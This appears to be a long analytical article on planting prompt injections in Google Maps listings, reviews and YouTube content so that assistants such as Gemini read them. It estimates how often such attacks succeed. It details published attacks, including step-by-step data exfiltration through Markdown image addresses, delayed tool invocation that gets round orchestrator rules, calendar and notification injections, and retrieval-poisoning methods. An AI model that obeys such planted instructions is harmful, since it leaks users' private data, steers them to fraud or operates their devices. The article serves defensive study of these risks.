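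The closest equivalent on Maps is the owner's description. If models respond to it the same way, a command would work better there than in most other fields, provided the assistant receives the description. The attacker may have to choose between a field that works well and one that reliably reaches the model. The comparison is loose, though, because a restaurant's name matters more to a recommendation than most fields in a professional profile do to the tasks in that test.

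There is a little evidence from commercial products. In *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants*, Search Engine World built a page of fake community reviews for an invented brand of earbuds and included a command that human visitors couldn't see. One of the twelve assistants obeyed the command, and three warned the user. This is mildly reassuring, but the test used only one page, which the testers made themselves. Some things would be harder for an attacker on Maps, because Google controls how a listing looks, so the attacker can't use the page's design to hide a command. But an assistant might trust a Google listing more than an unfamiliar website.

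The closest test involving a restaurant used Reddit. According to Tom's Guide's *A 13-word Reddit comment can trick AI search into recommending scams*, researchers added a short comment praising an invented restaurant to a thread about food in Austin. They ran the full attack only on three open-source research agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. For commercial tools, they measured how often each cited user-written content. It made up about 12% of citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% in OpenAI's Deep Research. A tool that rarely cites users' posts gives an attacker fewer opportunities, though it may also read posts it doesn't cite.

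The comment was a false recommendation rather than a command. Developers have good reason to make a Maps summariser drop sentences addressed to an AI assistant, but much less reason to make it drop praise for a restaurant's food, which people expect in reviews. An attacker who only wants customers for a fraudulent restaurant may therefore do better with false reviews than with an injection.

Scammers already use false facts in this way. Frank on Fraud's *AI Search Poisoning* reports that researchers at the security company Aurascape found fake customer-service numbers in Yelp reviews, in YouTube videos and on hacked websites, and that AI search tools passed such numbers on to users. One victim, Rivlin, called a number and reached someone who knew his pickup location and quoted accurate prices. He gave his credit card details and found fraudulent charges the next morning. A version of this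 scam existed on Maps before assistants were involved. In 2017 Fortune described bogus locksmiths who put fake phone numbers on their Maps listings, quoted a low price and demanded more on arrival.

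## How planted content is published, found and read

An assistant can obey a command in a fraudulent restaurant's name only if Google accepts the listing, leaves it online, returns it for a user's question and passes the name to the model intact. The same four conditions apply to a planted review, edit or video. Google publishes a fair amount about how it accepts and removes content, but much less about how it ranks content or how much of a contributor's wording reaches a model.

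### How Maps checks listings, reviews and edits

In 2023 people were adding more than 20 million reviews, photos, changes of opening hours and other contributions to Google Maps every day, according to *How Google Maps protects against fake content* (Wichiencharoen, 2023). Staff can't read that many, so software makes most of the decisions. Google states in its Maps transparency report that it automatically assesses every review, photo and suggested edit before publishing it. Adding a missing place also counts as an edit, and a single edit can propose the place's name, location and category. In 2024 more published edits concerned names than any other detail, so a change of name isn't suspicious in itself.

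*New ways AI helps keep business information trustworthy* (Leader, 2025) describes a Google model, trained with Gemini's help, that identifies suspicious edits to business profiles. Changing a listing from a coffee house to a café is fine, but changing it from a café to a plumber is suspicious. This should help against someone who takes over an existing listing. It is less obviously useful against a listing that was fraudulent from the start, because there is no earlier version to compare it with.

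In April 2026, alongside the Gemini check on proposed names, Google announced that verified owners now get an email about important edits to their profiles before the edits go live (Samantaray, 2026, *New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps*). A real restaurant's owner would probably notice a command in the new name, but if an attacker owned the listing, the email would go to him.

Content can also disappear after Google has published it. Google rechecks reviews, sometimes months later, as it learns to recognise new kinds of abuse. If a place suddenly receives a lot of spam reviews, Google removes them, pauses new ones and displays a notice. Information from other sources may overwrite even an approved edit, according to Google's *Maps user-generated content policy*.

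Leader and Samantaray give Google's totals for the last two years, and the transparency report supplies the number of reviews published in 2024:

| Google Maps | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews blocked or removed | over 240 million | over 292 million |
| Edits blocked or removed | over 70 million | 79 million |
| Fake business profiles blocked or removed | over 12 million | over 13 million |
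| Accounts restricted from posting | over 900,000 | over 782,000 |
| Reviews published | 999 million | over 1 billion |

For every 100 reviews that Google published, it blocked or removed about 24 in 2024 and 29 in 2025. The rise could mean that spammers were busier or that Google got better at catching them. An attacker's chance of success depends on how many bad reviews Google missed, which these figures don't include. Google doesn't publish an estimate of that number, and it would be hard to make one.

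Leader reports that in 2024 Google removed over 10,000 listings run by a single group, which had impersonated real locksmiths to take over unclaimed profiles. The group evidently got thousands of listings past the initial checks. But once Google had identified the group, it could remove the listings together, so an attacker with many listings may lose them all at once.

### How YouTube checks videos and comments

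YouTube also relies mainly on software to find videos that break its rules. Any logged-in user can report a video, and human reviewers then decide whether it breaks the rules, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs*. YouTube removed 11.15 million videos between April and June 2026. Software was the first to detect about 11 million of them, and users were the first to flag only 123,855, according to Business Standard's *India leads the world in YouTube video takedowns, ahead of the US*. In the same quarter, YouTube removed nearly 1.55 billion comments and closed 2.73 million channels, which took down another 86.68 million videos.

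Most of the individually removed videos were taken down for reasons unrelated to deception, with child safety accounting for 68.2%. YouTube deals with spam mainly by closing whole channels and filtering comments. In an older quarter covered by Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement*, spam, misleading content and scams made up about 1% of removed videos, but 87% of closed channels and 82% of removed comments. This system is well suited to catching spammers who open a channel and fill it with junk, but not to catching someone who has an ordinary channel with one altered transcript.

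The older report also includes view counts for videos before YouTube removed them. About 55% had no views, and another 25% had ten or fewer. Only 1.27% had more than 10,000, but YouTube removed 9.46 million videos that quarter, so this is still about 120,000 videos. These numbers are encouraging, but they cover only the videos YouTube caught.

### What malware videos show about removal

Deceptive videos that stay up are better documented. In *From Cracks to Crooks*, Vakilinia (2025) studied videos that advertise free copies of paid software, or cheats for games, and lead viewers to malware, mostly programs that steal passwords and other data. He searched for videos from 2025 about 17 programs and games and identified 175 that were potentially distributing malware. By 19 July 2025 they had 3.5 million views, an average of about 20,000 each. More than half of the views were on videos about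 Roblox, a game popular with children.

He kept the search small to avoid straining YouTube's systems, so there were probably many more such videos. The view counts are less reliable because the people behind these campaigns may inflate them.

Attackers spread the videos by hijacking established, trusted channels, which already have subscribers and face fewer restrictions on uploads and links. They show a recording of the software apparently working and fill the comments with thanks from supposedly satisfied users. Some edit an older post on another hijacked channel to add the harmful link. Vakilinia suspects that YouTube doesn't always recheck edited posts. If so, an attacker might also plant an instruction by editing an old comment.

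Vakilinia reported several of the videos to YouTube, which acknowledged his message but left them up for a long time. This is one researcher's experience, but it gives little reason to expect YouTube to remove planted instructions quickly. Viewers could see that the malware videos advertised cracked software and could report them, but a reviewer who watched a video with captions off would not notice an altered transcript.

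He also found that some attackers had set up a video's title and description so that automated scanners received harmless text while people saw the advertisement. He told Google about this. Because the two versions can differ, YouTube has to check for planted instructions in what an assistant receives as well as in what appears on the page.

### Whether the filters would notice a command

Google's existing rules are probably broad enough to ban planted instructions. Maps bans reviews that don't reflect a genuine experience of the place, which would cover a command to an assistant. For web search, Google now defines spam to include attempts to manipulate the AI-generated answers in its results. According to PPC Land (2026), this wording dates from 15 May and introduced no new rules. It's less clear whether the search policy also covers a review that Gemini reads inside the Maps app.

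Detection is harder because, according to Google, deception in fake reviews is "rarely obvious simply by looking at the content of the review". Google's *Featured protections* explains that the company's models therefore check whether an account has links to suspicious accounts or paid review operations, whether a place has suddenly received many five-star ratings, and whether the reviewer has a conflict of interest. Google removed 188 million reviews for fake engagement in 2024. A single review containing a command, posted from an old, ordinary account, would show none of these signs. The command would be obvious from the text, but a filter built mainly around accounts and timing could give the text little weight.

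YouTube's filters have a related limitation. YouTube says in a document for Singapore's media regulator that machine learning helps it find material similar to what it has already removed. If it has removed few planted instructions, its models have had few examples to learn from. The Gemini check on place names may do better, because a language model can recognise a sentence addressed to an assistant without having seen a similar one on Maps. Nobody outside Google appears to have tested this.

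Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *SearchInject*, tested what different filters catch. Most of the researchers work at Google, but they used 5,183 scientific abstracts, not Maps or YouTube. They added pages that contained planted instructions and used familiar spam techniques, such as stuffing the title with search terms, to rank highly. In about 90% of cases without a filter, the planted page was among the ten that would go to the model.

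A filter that looked for signs of spam reduced this to 14%, but it removed so many legitimate pages that a standard measure of search quality fell by almost a quarter. A filter that looked for instruction-like language did little damage to the results but left the figure at 42%. Combining both kinds of evidence with each page's relevance to the question reduced it to 15% with almost no loss of quality.

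The spam filter did well because the pages looked like spam. A fraudulent restaurant with a plausible category and a short description might not look like spam, and detection would then depend on the command itself. The 42% figure is therefore more relevant to Maps, though neither figure transfers directly. Zhou and colleagues also fixed their pages in advance, whereas an attacker who knew about the filter could change the wording until it got through. Even with fixed pages, some kinds of request got past the combined filter about half the time.

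### How Maps chooses which places to return

A listing that stays online can't harm an assistant until the assistant retrieves it. Google tells business owners that local results depend mainly on relevance, distance and popularity. Relevance is how well the profile matches the search. Distance is measured from the person searching, or from Google's estimate of their location. Popularity, which Google also calls prominence, is how well known the business is, based partly on how many websites link to it and how many reviews it has. Nobody can pay for a higher position, and Google keeps the details of the formula secret.

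Someone who lists a fake restaurant has considerable control over relevance, because he fills in the profile, and some control over distance, because he chooses the address. But a new restaurant has few reviews and no reputation, and he can't add those through the profile. Verifying the business helps it to appear, but verification is an extra check that a nonexistent restaurant has to pass.

An assistant is less likely than a person to come across an unpopular listing. A person can keep scrolling past the twentieth restaurant on the map, but Google's search tool for outside assistants returns at most five places. If the tool ranks places as Maps does, a listing in fortieth position never reaches the model. A fraudulent restaurant would therefore have little chance in central Paris, where it has many competitors, and a better chance in a small town or for an unusual request such as Georgian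 food after midnight.

With YouTube, ranking is often not involved, because the user has already chosen a video and pastes in its address. The attacker still has to get people to choose his video, which the malware campaigns show is possible. He can avoid this by commenting on someone else's popular video, provided the assistant reads the comments.

### Retrieval by text similarity

Many assistants search collections of documents in another way, by comparing the meaning of the question with the meaning of each text. An embedding model turns each of them into a list of numbers, or vector, and texts about similar things get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure is cosine similarity. For a question with vector *q* and a document with vector *d*, it is

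sim(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. Dividing by the bottom line removes the effect of the vectors' lengths, so the value lies between −1 and 1. The system then passes the *k* documents with the highest values to the language model. If *k* is five, a planted text reaches the model only when it is more similar to the question than the fifth most similar ordinary document.

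*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) used this kind of system to derive two conditions that an attacker must meet. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from documents it has just retrieved. The retrieval condition is that the planted text is among the top *k* results for the chosen question. The generation condition is that the text, once in the context, leads the model to give the attacker's answer.

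A planted text must be retrieved and must also change the answer, and these two conditions can conflict. A text identical to the question would meet the first almost perfectly but might not change the answer, while a text that argues strongly for a false answer might not resemble the question closely enough to be retrieved. Zou and colleagues wrote one part of each text to meet the first condition and another part to meet the second. With five planted texts per question in a database of nearly 2.7 million texts, they got the answer they wanted 97% of the time.

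The planted texts in that study were mostly false information rather than commands, and the researchers chose the questions in advance. Planting five texts also gives an attacker five chances to reach the top of the list. The study is now best known for its two conditions, which apply equally to a command in a restaurant's name.

Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, tested how often planted text is retrieved. They took 11 standard collections, from financial questions to scientific abstracts, and added one planted text for each of 100 questions per collection. An ordinary planted command never appeared in the top five results. When they attached a short string of tokens that software had optimised for similarity to the question, the text was nearly always retrieved on most collections, and usually more than 80% of the time on the hardest ones. Producing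 the string cost as little as 21 cents per question.

The result for ordinary commands is not very reassuring, because the command in that test was unrelated to the questions and there was no reason for a search system to return it. A restaurant listing, however, is relevant to questions about restaurants even before an attacker adds anything to it.

The near-perfect result has limits too. The string works best when the attacker knows which embedding model the target uses. A string that Chang and colleagues optimised on a small open model succeeded only 10% of the time against OpenAI's embedding model. They also didn't optimise the string to make sense to readers, so it could look very strange in a place name. And similarity alone isn't enough to beat a map search that also weighs distance and reviews.

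Their most useful finding for Maps and YouTube is that the attack was more likely to fail when the existing documents closely matched the question. The size of the collection made no clear difference. One with 8.8 million documents was about as vulnerable as one with 36,000. In one medical collection, the fifth-best document had an average similarity of about 0.64 to the question, and the attack always worked. In a large collection of web passages, that average was 0.75 when the attack succeeded and 0.82 when it failed.

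Public experiments with AI search fit this pattern. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, BBC reporter Thomas Germain describes how in 20 minutes he got both to tell people that he was the world's best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. Probably few other pages addressed that question. There is less evidence for questions that more pages address. Truelogic's *Google Extends Spam Enforcement to AI-Generated Answers; Cornell Research Reveals Detection Challenge* is a marketing agency's summary of a Cornell Tech preprint, apparently the Reddit test with the invented restaurant. It reports that the planted words put a recommendation into 38% to 51% of sessions with AI research agents.

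Scammers have got AI systems to find their planted text without using optimisation software. In the campaign with false customer-service numbers, they surrounded each number with words that people would probably search for. Gizmodo describes this as easier to do on YouTube, Yelp and other sites with user content than by breaking into a university's website. The OECD entry *Google AI Overviews Directs Users to Scam Phone Numbers* (2025) records that Google's AI summaries repeatedly displayed fraudulent support numbers and that callers lost money. These cases all involved false information, which may face weaker filters than commands would, but they show that strangers can get large commercial systems to find their text without much effort.

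### From the search results to the context

A retrieved record may no longer contain the planted instruction when it reaches the model. Google's summaries of places and reviews may leave it out, and length limits can cut it off. Zhou and colleagues gave their test models five sources of at most 450 characters each, which is shorter than many reviews and far shorter than a video transcript. If a system keeps only the beginning of each source, it drops any command at the end.

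A command planted in a long transcript may not reach the model. Some embedding models accept only about 500 tokens at once, so a system may split the transcript into passages and retrieve only those that match the user's question. If the command sits in its own passage, that passage has to match the question too. Rehberger didn't face this problem in 2023, because his video was short and the user had supplied its address.

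A model may not follow a planted instruction even when it receives the instruction intact. In a follow-up test, Zhou and colleagues made sure that the shortened sources still contained the instruction, and each of the 104 planted pages they selected was among the five sources given to the model. They could not confirm that either of two small models carried out the instruction in any case, though a few cases were too ambiguous to judge.

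### A worked estimate of reach

An invented example shows how the gates combine. None of these numbers is a measurement. Suppose that people ask assistants 10,000 questions a month for which a particular planted listing would be relevant. The listing has a 0.5 chance of staying online, a 0.02 chance of being retrieved for any one question, and a 0.01 chance of being obeyed when the model reads it. Then

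10,000 × 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 1

The attacker can expect one altered answer a month. If the assistant's permissions allow the harmful action in one case out of ten, he can expect about one harmful action every ten months. The example assumes that Google has already accepted the listing and that the command always reaches the model intact. If summaries removed the command nine times out of ten, both rates would be a tenth as high.

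Although the average is one altered answer a month, the attacker would get none in slightly more than half of all months. If Google removes the listing at the start of the month, there are none. If the listing stays, the average is two, but about one such month in seven would still pass without any by chance.

Changing one number at a time gives an idea of what matters:

| Change to the invented example | Altered answers a month |
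|---|---|
| No change | 1 |
| Listing always stays online (0.5 becomes 1) | 2 |
| Google removes nine in ten such listings (0.5 becomes 0.1) | 0.2 |
| Retrieval rises from 0.02 to 0.2 | 10 |
| Retrieval rises from 0.02 to 0.8 | 40 |
| Obedience rises from 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 |

Doubling any of the factors doubles the result, but some have more room to rise than others. The chance that the content stays online is already 50%, so raising it can at most double the attacker's return. The chance that a model obeys the content is set at 0.01, so it could in principle rise a hundredfold. That estimate may be too low, because *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) found that two recent models followed planted content they could see in 12% to 13% of test runs.

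Retrieval is probably the stage that matters most to an attacker, because it is the one he can influence most. He can't retrain somebody else's model, but he can choose a town, a cuisine or a topic with little competition. In Chang and colleagues' tests, carefully prepared text was retrieved nearly always and careless text never.

### Why the factors may not be independent

Multiplying the chances is valid only if each one assumes the listing passed the earlier gates. The 0.01 has to be the obedience rate for listings that survived moderation and were retrieved. That rate may differ from the one measured in a laboratory, where researchers put the text straight into the context.

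Some of the connections work against the attacker, because an improvement at one gate makes another harder to pass. A command blunt enough to strongly affect a model is also easier for a filter to recognise. Buying a hundred five-star reviews would make the fraudulent restaurant more popular, but Google looks for sudden runs of them. A listing that appears for many people is also more likely to be reported. Multiplying the best figure for each gate would therefore exaggerate the danger.

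A planted listing also tends to be less likely to be retrieved for common questions than for rare ones. Suppose the attacker switches to a rare request that people make 100 times a month, and his listing is retrieved for 80% of them. With the other numbers unchanged, he gets 0.4 altered answers a month, fewer than before. Germain's hot-dog page was almost certain to be retrieved, but almost nobody would have asked the question without hearing about his experiment. A serious attacker would look for questions that are common enough to be worthwhile and that few existing listings answer well.

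Other correlations between retrieval and obedience can help the attacker. Suppose two assistants each receive half of the 10,000 questions. One retrieves the listing 4% of the time and obeys it in 2% of those cases, while the other never retrieves it and would never obey it. The average rates are still 2% and 1%, but the attacker gets two altered answers a month instead of one, all from the same assistant. If the assistant that retrieves the listing is the one that never obeys, he gets none. An estimate based on averages across assistants can therefore be far too high or far too low, and a useful one would need each product's retrieval and obedience rates.

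## What a misled assistant can do to its user

The harm from one altered answer a month depends on the assistant, and could range from a disappointing dinner to a stranger watching through the user's phone camera. An attacker who plants an instruction can misuse only the abilities that the developer built in and the user switched on, so an assistant that only writes text can do less harm than one that also reads email or controls the heating.

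The most detailed evidence is still the August 2025 study by Nassi and colleagues. They describe 14 attack scenarios against Gemini, delivered by calendar invitation, email or shared document, and rate 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical. They report new demonstrations of 11 of the scenarios. For phishing, they infer that an attack is possible from one they had carried out with a harmless link. They credit the false-memory attack to Johann Rehberger and describe an email worm as something an attacker could build.

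The researchers ran the experiments on their own Google accounts and don't report how often each attack worked. In its statement in the paper, Google calls the scenarios "theoretical", which is odd because the researchers had sent it videos of attacks on the live product.

### Slanted answers and phishing links

An assistant can give a slanted answer even if all it can do is reply. In one demonstration, the user asked about upcoming meetings, and the title of one invitation contained a planted instruction. When the user then said thank you, the assistant recommended investing in a Kickstarter project and gave a link to it. In another demonstration, Google Assistant read out a false medical diagnosis and a string of abuse when the user asked about meetings.

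Slanted answers are also among the easiest things for an attacker to get from a model. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Ben Nassi co-wrote, divides attacks into up to seven stages. After getting an instruction into the context, an attacker may need a jailbreak, which is text that makes a model do something it has learned to refuse. The jailbreak is unnecessary if the instruction asks for something the model would do anyway. A user who wants a restaurant has already asked for a recommendation, so the instruction only has to change which restaurant the model names.

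For phishing, the assistant also has to display a link. The Kickstarter link was harmless, but an attacker could use the same method to send people to a page that asks for a password or card number. Nassi and colleagues expect users to trust a link from Google's assistant more than one in a text message. They didn't measure this, but it seems right. A creator would have had the same reason to trust the link that YouTube's Ask Studio displayed.

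They rate the privacy impact of phishing as critical but the financial impact as moderate, meaning a loss of less than $1,000. Their reason is that many countries require a PIN for card payments above $200. This reasoning fits payments in shops better than online ones, so the financial rating may be too low.

Both harms would be easy to cause through a map listing. A table-booking link would look less strange in an answer about restaurants than a Kickstarter pitch does after a list of meetings.

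### False memories

An ordinary injection stops working when the conversation ends. But Gemini's Saved Info feature can store information about a user for later conversations. A planted instruction that adds something to this memory can influence answers long after the original content is gone. Nassi and colleagues give the example of a saved instruction to always recommend a particular investment.

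A false memory saved by the assistant would be especially useful to someone who plants instructions in public content. A user might come across a fraudulent restaurant listing only once, but that would be enough to create the memory, which would remain even if Google removed the listing.

Rehberger demonstrated the attack against Gemini's web version in early 2025. In SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026), Or Yair, one of the three researchers behind the invitation study, says the method they used for other tools failed to save memories or schedule recurring tasks. He suspected that Google checked these features more strictly.

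His new attack, which arrived in a phone notification, succeeded at both. It made Gemini remember the user's name as "Danny" and schedule a task to read the user's recent messages every day at 8 PM. The false name is harmless, and Yair doesn't describe a saved instruction that did damage in a later conversation. The scheduled task is more worrying because it could give an attacker a daily chance to send the assistant new instructions.

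A false memory can also spread between devices. Kaspersky's *Attacks on Gemini* points out that the assistant's memory belongs to the user's account, so a message to someone's phone could affect the assistant that handles their work email on a computer.

### How private data leaves through a web address

To steal private data, an attacker needs the data to be in the assistant's context and needs a way to get it out. A web address can carry the data out because it can include other information besides a page's location. For example, the address of a search results page often includes the search terms. The owner of a web server can record every address requested from it, so if an assistant writes private data into an address on the attacker's server, the attacker receives the data as soon as anything requests that address.

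Rehberger's 2023 attack on Bard, which he describes on Embrace the Red, worked like this:

1. Rehberger put a planted instruction in a Google Doc, and the user opened the document in a conversation with Bard.
2. Bard followed the instruction and wrote an image into its reply, using Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text. It put the first 20 words of the conversation into the image's address.
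3. Bard's web page converted the notation into an ordinary web image.
4. The user's browser requested the image from that address so that it could display it. The user didn't have to click anything.
5. A program at the address saved the words to a document that Rehberger could read.

Google guarded against the fourth step by letting Bard's page load images only from a list of approved places. But the list included Google's own domains, and Google lets the public run small programs on some of them, so Rehberger could put his recording program at an approved address. He needed ten attempts to write an instruction that worked.

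The attack leaked the user's conversation without needing access to their email or calendar. That conversation can be sensitive if the user has been asking about an illness or a divorce. A command in a map listing could leak a conversation the same way from any assistant that loads images from addresses the model has written.

In the Ask Studio attack, the creator had to click a link, but on Android phones Gemini could open a web address itself. Nassi and colleagues sent the victim two invitations. One made Gemini write an address that contained the titles of the victim's meetings, and the other made Gemini open it when the victim said thanks. The request sent the titles of six meetings to a server that logged it. The researchers also used a planted email to leak the subject line of another message in the same way.

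Even if a web address contains no private data, opening it sends the server the phone's IP address, which identifies its internet connection and indicates roughly where it is. Nassi and colleagues used this to locate the user, and they also made the phone start downloading a file. In Yair's later tests, Gemini seemed to refuse to open web addresses with extra data attached.

### A leak through the calendar

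Even an assistant that never opens or displays a web address can leak data. In January 2026 The Hacker News reported that Miggo, a security company, had attacked Gemini using only Google Calendar. Miggo put an instruction in the description of an invitation. When the user asked an ordinary question, such as whether there were any meetings on Tuesday, Gemini summarised all of that day's meetings, including private ones. It then saved the summary in a new calendar event and gave the user a harmless reply. With the calendar settings many companies use, the attacker could read the new event.

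Google had by then added defences in response to the invitation study, including a separate model to detect malicious prompts. According to Dataconomy's *Miggo Security bypasses Google Gemini defenses via calendar invites* (2026), Miggo's instructions got past that model because they looked harmless. This is plausible, since people ask Gemini both to summarise meetings and to create events. The harm came from combining the two in a calendar that an outsider could read. Google has since blocked the attack.

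The same problem can arise wherever an assistant can write something that an outsider can read. Praetorian, another security company, gave developers a similar warning about form fields, logs, databases and files. But Miggo's version suits a targeted attack better than one made through a public listing, because whoever plants the listing usually can't see the victim's calendar.

### Actions in the home and on the phone

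The invitation attacks with physical effects had to get around Gemini's rule that only the orchestrator may launch another agent. This rule would have blocked an instruction that immediately asked for the Google Home agent, which controls smart-home devices.

Nassi and colleagues used delayed tool invocation, a method Rehberger had published. In the invitation's title, they instructed Gemini to wait until the user said something like "thanks". When the user did, the orchestrator called Google Home. The researchers used this method to open a window, switch on a boiler and control the lights.

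On Android, researchers could also reach other apps through the agent that operates the phone. They made Gemini start Zoom and stream the user's video into the attacker's meeting. An instruction in the subject line of an email had the same result, so the attack didn't depend on the calendar.

Some attacks need only one agent. The calendar agent that read the invitation, for example, also deleted the meeting. A Maps agent that looks up restaurants, however, would presumably have no tool for deleting meetings or opening windows, so an instruction in a restaurant's name would have to reach those tools through the orchestrator, as the instruction in the window attack did.

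The proposed worm would combine several of these steps. It would use the email leak to collect the addresses of the victim's contacts, then email them the same instruction. Attacks with several stages are no longer unusual among published cases. Brodt and colleagues reviewed 36 prominent studies and incidents and sorted attacks into seven stages. Their abstract says at least 21 cases went through four or more stages, while their introduction says at least 15. Because they chose prominent cases, we can't infer from either number what a typical attack looks like.

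### Phone notifications and the zero-click prediction

Besides warning about digital mines, Nassi and colleagues predicted zero-click attacks on assistants that process incoming data automatically. Their example was Apple Intelligence, which summarises notifications as messages arrive. An attacker would only have to send a message, and the victim wouldn't have to ask the assistant anything.

In a June 2026 report, Yair describes sending planted instructions to Gemini's voice assistant in notifications from messaging apps, including WhatsApp, Slack, Signal and SMS. The attack was not zero-click, because Gemini read the notifications only when the user asked it to. To make Gemini open a window or save a memory, the attack also needed the user to answer a harmless-sounding question aloud. Gemini then treated the answer as permission for the action.

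The extra step may not protect people much. When Gemini asks a question, it turns on the microphone and waits for a reply. People also tend to have notifications read to them when their hands are busy, such as when driving, so they may answer without looking at the screen.

The attack reproduced almost all the outcomes of the invitation study, even though Google had added defences against them. Yair's first attempts with the old delay method all failed, so he had to find a new one. His Zoom demonstration was somewhat artificial, because he configured the test phone so that a trusted web address led to his own server. A real attacker would have needed to control an address that Google trusted.

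The attacker could also cause harm without using any tools. Gemini could falsely tell the user that their manager had sent a message asking them to put research documents in a particular online folder. The attacker didn't need to know a contact's name, because Gemini could take one from the user's real notifications. A message that seems to come from a manager might persuade someone to hand over company documents, which a false restaurant recommendation is unlikely to do.

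SafeBreach reported the problem to Google on 17 August 2025. On 14 November, Google confirmed that improvements to its classifier had stopped the attacks. Jungco (2026) reports in *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* that the researchers found no evidence that anyone had used the attack on real victims.

Notifications did become a route for attack, as Nassi and colleagues expected, but the victim still had to start the conversation. The test supports their warning about Maps only indirectly, because Yair's attacker could reach many people but still had to send each of them a message.

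### What a restaurant question gives the attacker

When a user asks for a restaurant, the assistant's context contains the question, the rest of the conversation and the retrieved places. In the Gemini assistant, it may also contain saved information about the user. The context doesn't contain the user's emails or meetings unless something else has added them.

| Harm | What the assistant needs | Does a restaurant question provide it? |
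|---|---|---|
| Slanted recommendation or abuse | The ability to reply | Yes |
| Phishing | The ability to display links | Yes, in an assistant that displays links |
| False memory | Permission to save information for later | No, this depends on the assistant |
| Leak of the conversation | An address that the app loads or opens, or that the user clicks | The conversation is there, but the way out depends on the app |
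| Leak of emails or meetings | Access to the user's account and a way out | No |
| Opening windows or starting Zoom | Control of home devices or phone apps | No |

An outcome marked "no" in the table may still be possible. The same Gemini assistant that looks up restaurants may also have access to the user's email and home devices. An instruction in a restaurant's name could then lead the orchestrator to use them, as the calendar attacks did. If a travel app connects a Gemini model only to Maps, the model has no tool for opening a window, so no instruction could make it open one.

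The attacker's motives also differ. Nassi and colleagues imagine a burglar who opens the windows of a particular apartment, or a fan who wants to watch a particular celebrity. Someone who plants a public listing doesn't know whose windows will open, so he would usually gain little from opening them. A stolen card number is useful whoever owns it, and a fraudulent restaurant profits from any customer. An untargeted attacker therefore has most reason to want the harms that need the least access.

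Brodt and colleagues point out that a single poisoned resource can affect every user whose application retrieves it. Small losses across many victims could make a fraud worthwhile for the attacker.

### How the researchers scored the risk

Nassi and colleagues adapted their risk scores from a car cybersecurity standard. They rate each attack's impact on the user's money, daily life, safety and privacy, from negligible to critical, and use the highest of the four ratings. Opening a window, for example, is severe for safety because a burglar could climb in and critical for privacy because somebody could photograph the user at home, so its overall impact is critical.

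They then score likelihood as the mean of six factors, each from 0 to 3:

likelihood = (equipment + expertise + window of opportunity + knowledge + preparation time + user interaction) / 6

A higher number means the factor makes the attack easier. An attack that needs only a laptop gets 3 for equipment, while one that needs a cluster of specialised processors gets 1. A mean of 2.4 or more counts as "very likely", and one from 1.8 up to 2.4 as "likely".

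By the paper's description, the invitation attacks get 3 for equipment, 2 for expertise because they need roughly the skills of a computing graduate, and 3 for the window of opportunity because the attacker can strike at any time. They get 2 for knowledge because the attacker has to know the victim's email address, 3 for preparation because it takes less than a day, and 2 for interaction because people often ask about their meetings. The mean of the six scores is 2.5, or "very likely".

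The paper's table doesn't quite match this description. Phishing scores 3 for knowledge, which means the attack needs only public information. If the other attacks also scored 3, their mean would be 2.67, which is still "very likely". Phishing scores 0 for interaction because the victim has to enter personal details. Its mean is 2.17 or 2.33, depending on the knowledge score, and both count as "likely".

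A grid combines likelihood with impact to give the final risk:

| Risk | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| Critical | Streaming video of the user, opening windows, leaking emails, worm |
| Very high | Leaking meetings, phishing |
| High | Abuse, switching on the boiler, controlling the lights, locating the user |
| Medium | Spam, deleting meetings, downloading a file |
| Low | Disinformation |

Ten of these 14 outcomes (71%) are high to critical risks, though the paper gives 73%. That figure would fit 11 out of 15, so the researchers may have counted the Zoom attack twice, once for each way of delivering it. The difference is too small to affect their argument. They estimate that combining defences would reduce all the risks to medium or below.

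The ratings are more useful for comparing attacks than for predicting how often they will happen, because "very likely" mostly means that the attack is easy to prepare and needs little from the victim.

### Scoring a map listing

The researchers' six factors apply easily to the fraudulent restaurant. The attacker doesn't need anyone's email address, so the knowledge score rises from 2 to 3. Preparation takes longer, because he has to create a listing and get it past Google's checks. The interaction score depends on how often people ask a question that could bring up the restaurant.

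Here are two possible cases beside the invitation attacks. The scores for the listings are estimates, not results from the paper:

| Factor | Invitation | Listing ready within a week, common question | Listing ready within a month, rare question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Expertise | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Window of opportunity | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Knowledge | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Preparation time | 3 | 2 | 1 |
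| User interaction | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Mean | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.17 |
| Category | Very likely | Very likely | Likely |

This scale wrongly gives a listing that takes less than a week to prepare and relates to a common question the same likelihood of success as an invitation. An invitation normally appears in the chosen victim's calendar under the default settings, whereas the listing has to compete with every other restaurant nearby.

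None of the six factors measures whether the victim's assistant ever retrieves the listing. The interaction score comes closest, but it covers only how often people ask a suitable question. Two restaurants in the same town could get identical scores even if Maps ranked one first and the other fortieth.

Adding retrieval as a seventh factor wouldn't solve this. If the listing for the common question got 0 for retrieval because no assistant ever found it, its total would still be 15, and dividing by seven gives 2.14, or "likely". High scores on other factors can offset a zero in an average, but an attack that takes little equipment or time still fails if no assistant reads the listing. The chance of retrieval has to be multiplied by the other chances, as it was in the estimate of altered answers a month.

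## How common planted instructions are

A "very likely" rating doesn't measure how many people have tried an attack. Several groups have searched the public web for planted instructions and found thousands. Site owners wrote most of them, often to confuse or turn away AI systems that collect their pages, and very few are meant to steal anything. None of these searches counted instructions in Google Maps listings or YouTube videos.

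### Searching an archive of web pages

The best counts come from Common Crawl, a public archive that saves copies of two to three billion web pages each month. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) processed about half of the October 2025 edition, or 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They compiled 3,963 phrases typical of injections, including many variations on telling a model to disregard its earlier instructions, and checked every page for them.

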